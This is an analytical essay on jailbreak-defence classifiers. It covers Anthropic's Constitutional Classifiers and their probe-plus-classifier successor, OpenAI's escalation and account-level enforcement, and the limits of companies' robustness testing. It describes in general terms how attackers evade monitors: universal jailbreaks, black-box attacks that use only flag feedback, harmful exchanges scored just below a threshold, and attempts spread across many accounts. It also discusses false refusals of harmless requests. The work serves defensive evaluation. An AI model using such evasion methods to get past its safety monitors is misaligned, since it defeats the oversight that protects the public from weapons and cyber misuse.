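Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing allowed and prohibited kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (prohibited), and had Claude generate training examples from it.

In a two-month bounty program, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours testing the first prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question in a prohibited set. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a less strict version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals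 by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

The 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of prompts, so it is a poor guide to how well the system withstands a person who keeps trying. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 participants who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

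The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The 2026 successor

The two original classifiers each checked only part of the exchange, and some attacks succeeded because neither part looked harmful on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the model's answer in the context of the user's message while the model is still writing.

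Attacks that got past the old classifiers often made the model's answers worse. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's theory of evasion, in which the version of an attack that passes may be of little use to the attacker. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some attacks harm answers far less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find better ones.

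The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so they next put a smaller classifier in front of it. In the final system, the first stage is an almost cost-free probe on Claude's activations. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic compared the systems by paying people to attack them. It counted an attack as high-risk if it answered at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model:

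| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

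Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of human testing. Participants in the bounty program also found none for the third system, but experts outside the program, using automated tools, did find some with substantial effort. The bounty results therefore reflect the abilities of participants who were evidently not the strongest attackers.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment starting in December 2025, in which the system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic alongside normal operation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025, which was a noisy estimate from 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, and the two intermediate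 systems refused even less.

The table gives another example of how refusal rates depend on the traffic. The first two systems had the same 0.1% target on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much of Claude's traffic as the other.

The 0.05% refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were mistakes. It amounts to 500 refusals per million exchanges, so if 100 of those million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be false alarms. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, because nearly all of the traffic is harmless.

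### What escalation changes

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Refusing all of these exchanges would have made Claude unusable for many people with harmless questions, especially scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe only passes exchanges on, so about 99% of those it escalates still get an answer.

The operator can choose the two thresholds for different purposes. In the version with two exchange classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and set the second to limit false alarms. Lowering the first threshold until it escalated 11% of traffic would double the second stage's workload, but harmless users would hardly notice.

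A harmful exchange that scores just below the first threshold still gets through, however good the second classifier is, because the second classifier never sees it. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. An attacker can succeed by evading either stage, so adding a lightweight first stage to an existing classifier, with that classifier's threshold unchanged, can only lower recall or leave it the same.

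Cunningham and colleagues offset this loss by combining the two scores. Both come as log-odds, and the final score for an escalated exchange is

0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

Anthropic hasn't published the real thresholds, but suppose the system escalates when the probe's score is at least 0 and refuses when the combined score is at least 2. An exchange with a probe score of 0 barely reaches the second stage, and it is refused only if the classifier's score is at least 4.4, which corresponds to a 99% probability of harm. If the probe score is 3, a classifier score of 0.8, or 69%, is enough. An exchange just above the first threshold is therefore unlikely to be refused unless the classifier is very confident, which makes the step at that threshold much smaller.

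Combining scores also improved recall. The probe and the classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so one could often make up for the other's errors. But the probe accounts for more than half of the final score, and its scores can shift when the model it reads is updated, so a new version of Claude could change the behavior of both thresholds at once.

The second threshold is as sharp as any single threshold, and when an operator moves it, the change directly affects users. But it applies to a more accurate score, and only a small share of traffic reaches it.

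OpenAI also uses escalation, but its first stage checks only a conversation's topic. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns relevant biology or cybersecurity topics, and a reasoning model then decides whether the content breaks the rules. An attacker may find it harder to hide a conversation's topic than its purpose. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's activations, trained and tuned separately for each model. When one of them flags an answer, the system pauses the answer while a second check runs, and resumes it if the content is harmless. A false alarm at the first threshold then causes a short delay for the user.

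### Watching accounts as well as messages

None of these systems shows its scores to users. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that still defeated leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, using only information about whether each attempt was flagged. The team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

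Hiding a classifier's scores is therefore not enough to protect it. The attacked classifiers were in service in November 2025, before Anthropic's shadow deployment of their successor, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would also work on the successor. The attack did set off many flags, and the accounts used for the research were exempt from bans that an ordinary account would probably have received. UK AISI concludes that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each interaction alone.

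Counting flags per account can help distinguish attackers from harmless users when a single message can't. Suppose each of a harmless user's messages has a 0.05% chance of being flagged. Over 1,000 messages, the user has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting at least five flags. An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with a 50% chance of being flagged, has a 99% chance of getting that many. An operator could find nearly all such attackers by investigating every account with at least five flags.

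Among 10 million harmless users like the one in the example, about 1,700 would reach five flags by chance. Real users vary more than that, and security researchers or virologists would reach five through their ordinary work. If 2% of a researcher's messages set off the classifier, 1,000 messages would produce 20 flags. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason.

OpenAI therefore gives an account a deeper automated review, and sometimes a manual one, when its record reaches certain risk levels. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to some capabilities, or suspend or ban it. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so these users in effect face a lower threshold than everyone else and may not know it. Businesses that serve many people through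 one account can label each person's traffic, so that one person's misuse doesn't affect the rest.

Conversely, people who prove who they are can get broader access. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that security professionals do for legitimate reasons, such as demonstrating that a flaw in a program can be exploited. The model completed 2.4% of these demonstrations with ordinary access and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives verified defenders. No single threshold could serve both groups, because a defender's request may be word for word the same as an attacker's, so the system needs information about the account to tell them apart.

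Attackers can respond by using more accounts. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a critique of OpenAI's safeguards for a 2025 product, argues that this is why bans won't work. In the example above, an attacker who spread 20 attempts over 20 accounts would get at most one flag per account. The operator would have to connect the accounts through payment details, timing or similarities between messages. Earlier tests of query detection offer some hope of doing this, though not against attackers who know about the detector. Identity checks make each new account harder to open, but they also exclude honest people who value their privacy.

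### Gaps in the companies' tests

In its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives these recalls for its misuse monitor:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures, so they can't show how good the monitor is. The test set was also deliberately difficult, combining borderline conversations, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples, so recall on ordinary misuse could be higher. OpenAI's monitor for its 2025 agent had a recall of 84%, but on a different test set, so the results can't show whether the newer monitor is better.

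The overall figures suggest that the monitor's checks on prompts and answers often miss the same cases, so using both adds much less recall than multiplying their error rates would predict. If a conversation counts as caught when either check flags it, independent misses would give an overall recall of about 95% in cybersecurity and about 99% in biology. Actual recall was 80.6% in cybersecurity, less than one point above the recall on answers alone, and 94.8% in biology.

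The nonprofit SecureBio found that the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In percentage points, the increase in correct refusals was about 4.5 times the increase in mistaken ones. SecureBio tested the model and its classifiers together, so the results can't show whether OpenAI moved a threshold, trained the model differently or did both.

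Testing only the complete system can hide the failure of one part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With the full safeguards on, every variant refused these requests, so a test of the complete system would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them even without the classifiers.

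The biggest gap is recall on attacks that nobody has found. If a company caught 90 harmful exchanges and later discovered 10 that it had missed, its measured recall is 90%. If another 40 passed unnoticed, the true recall is 64%, but neither the company's records nor more testing of known attacks would show the difference.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how large this gap can be. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak that barely affected the model's ability. When the safeguards weren't blocking, the jailbroken model had a success rate of 83.0% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, and it never succeeded after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Yet UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers had an advantage over ordinary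 attackers because they could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak, and UK AISI expected further testing to find more.

A fix may also go untested. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI then made several changes. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the model that UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied for the retest had a configuration problem.

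Test results in one area are also weak evidence about others. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers all covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, attributes recent improvements to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, and reports that robustness varies widely between domains and providers. A company that has spent years on its biology classifier may have done far less work on detecting fraud.
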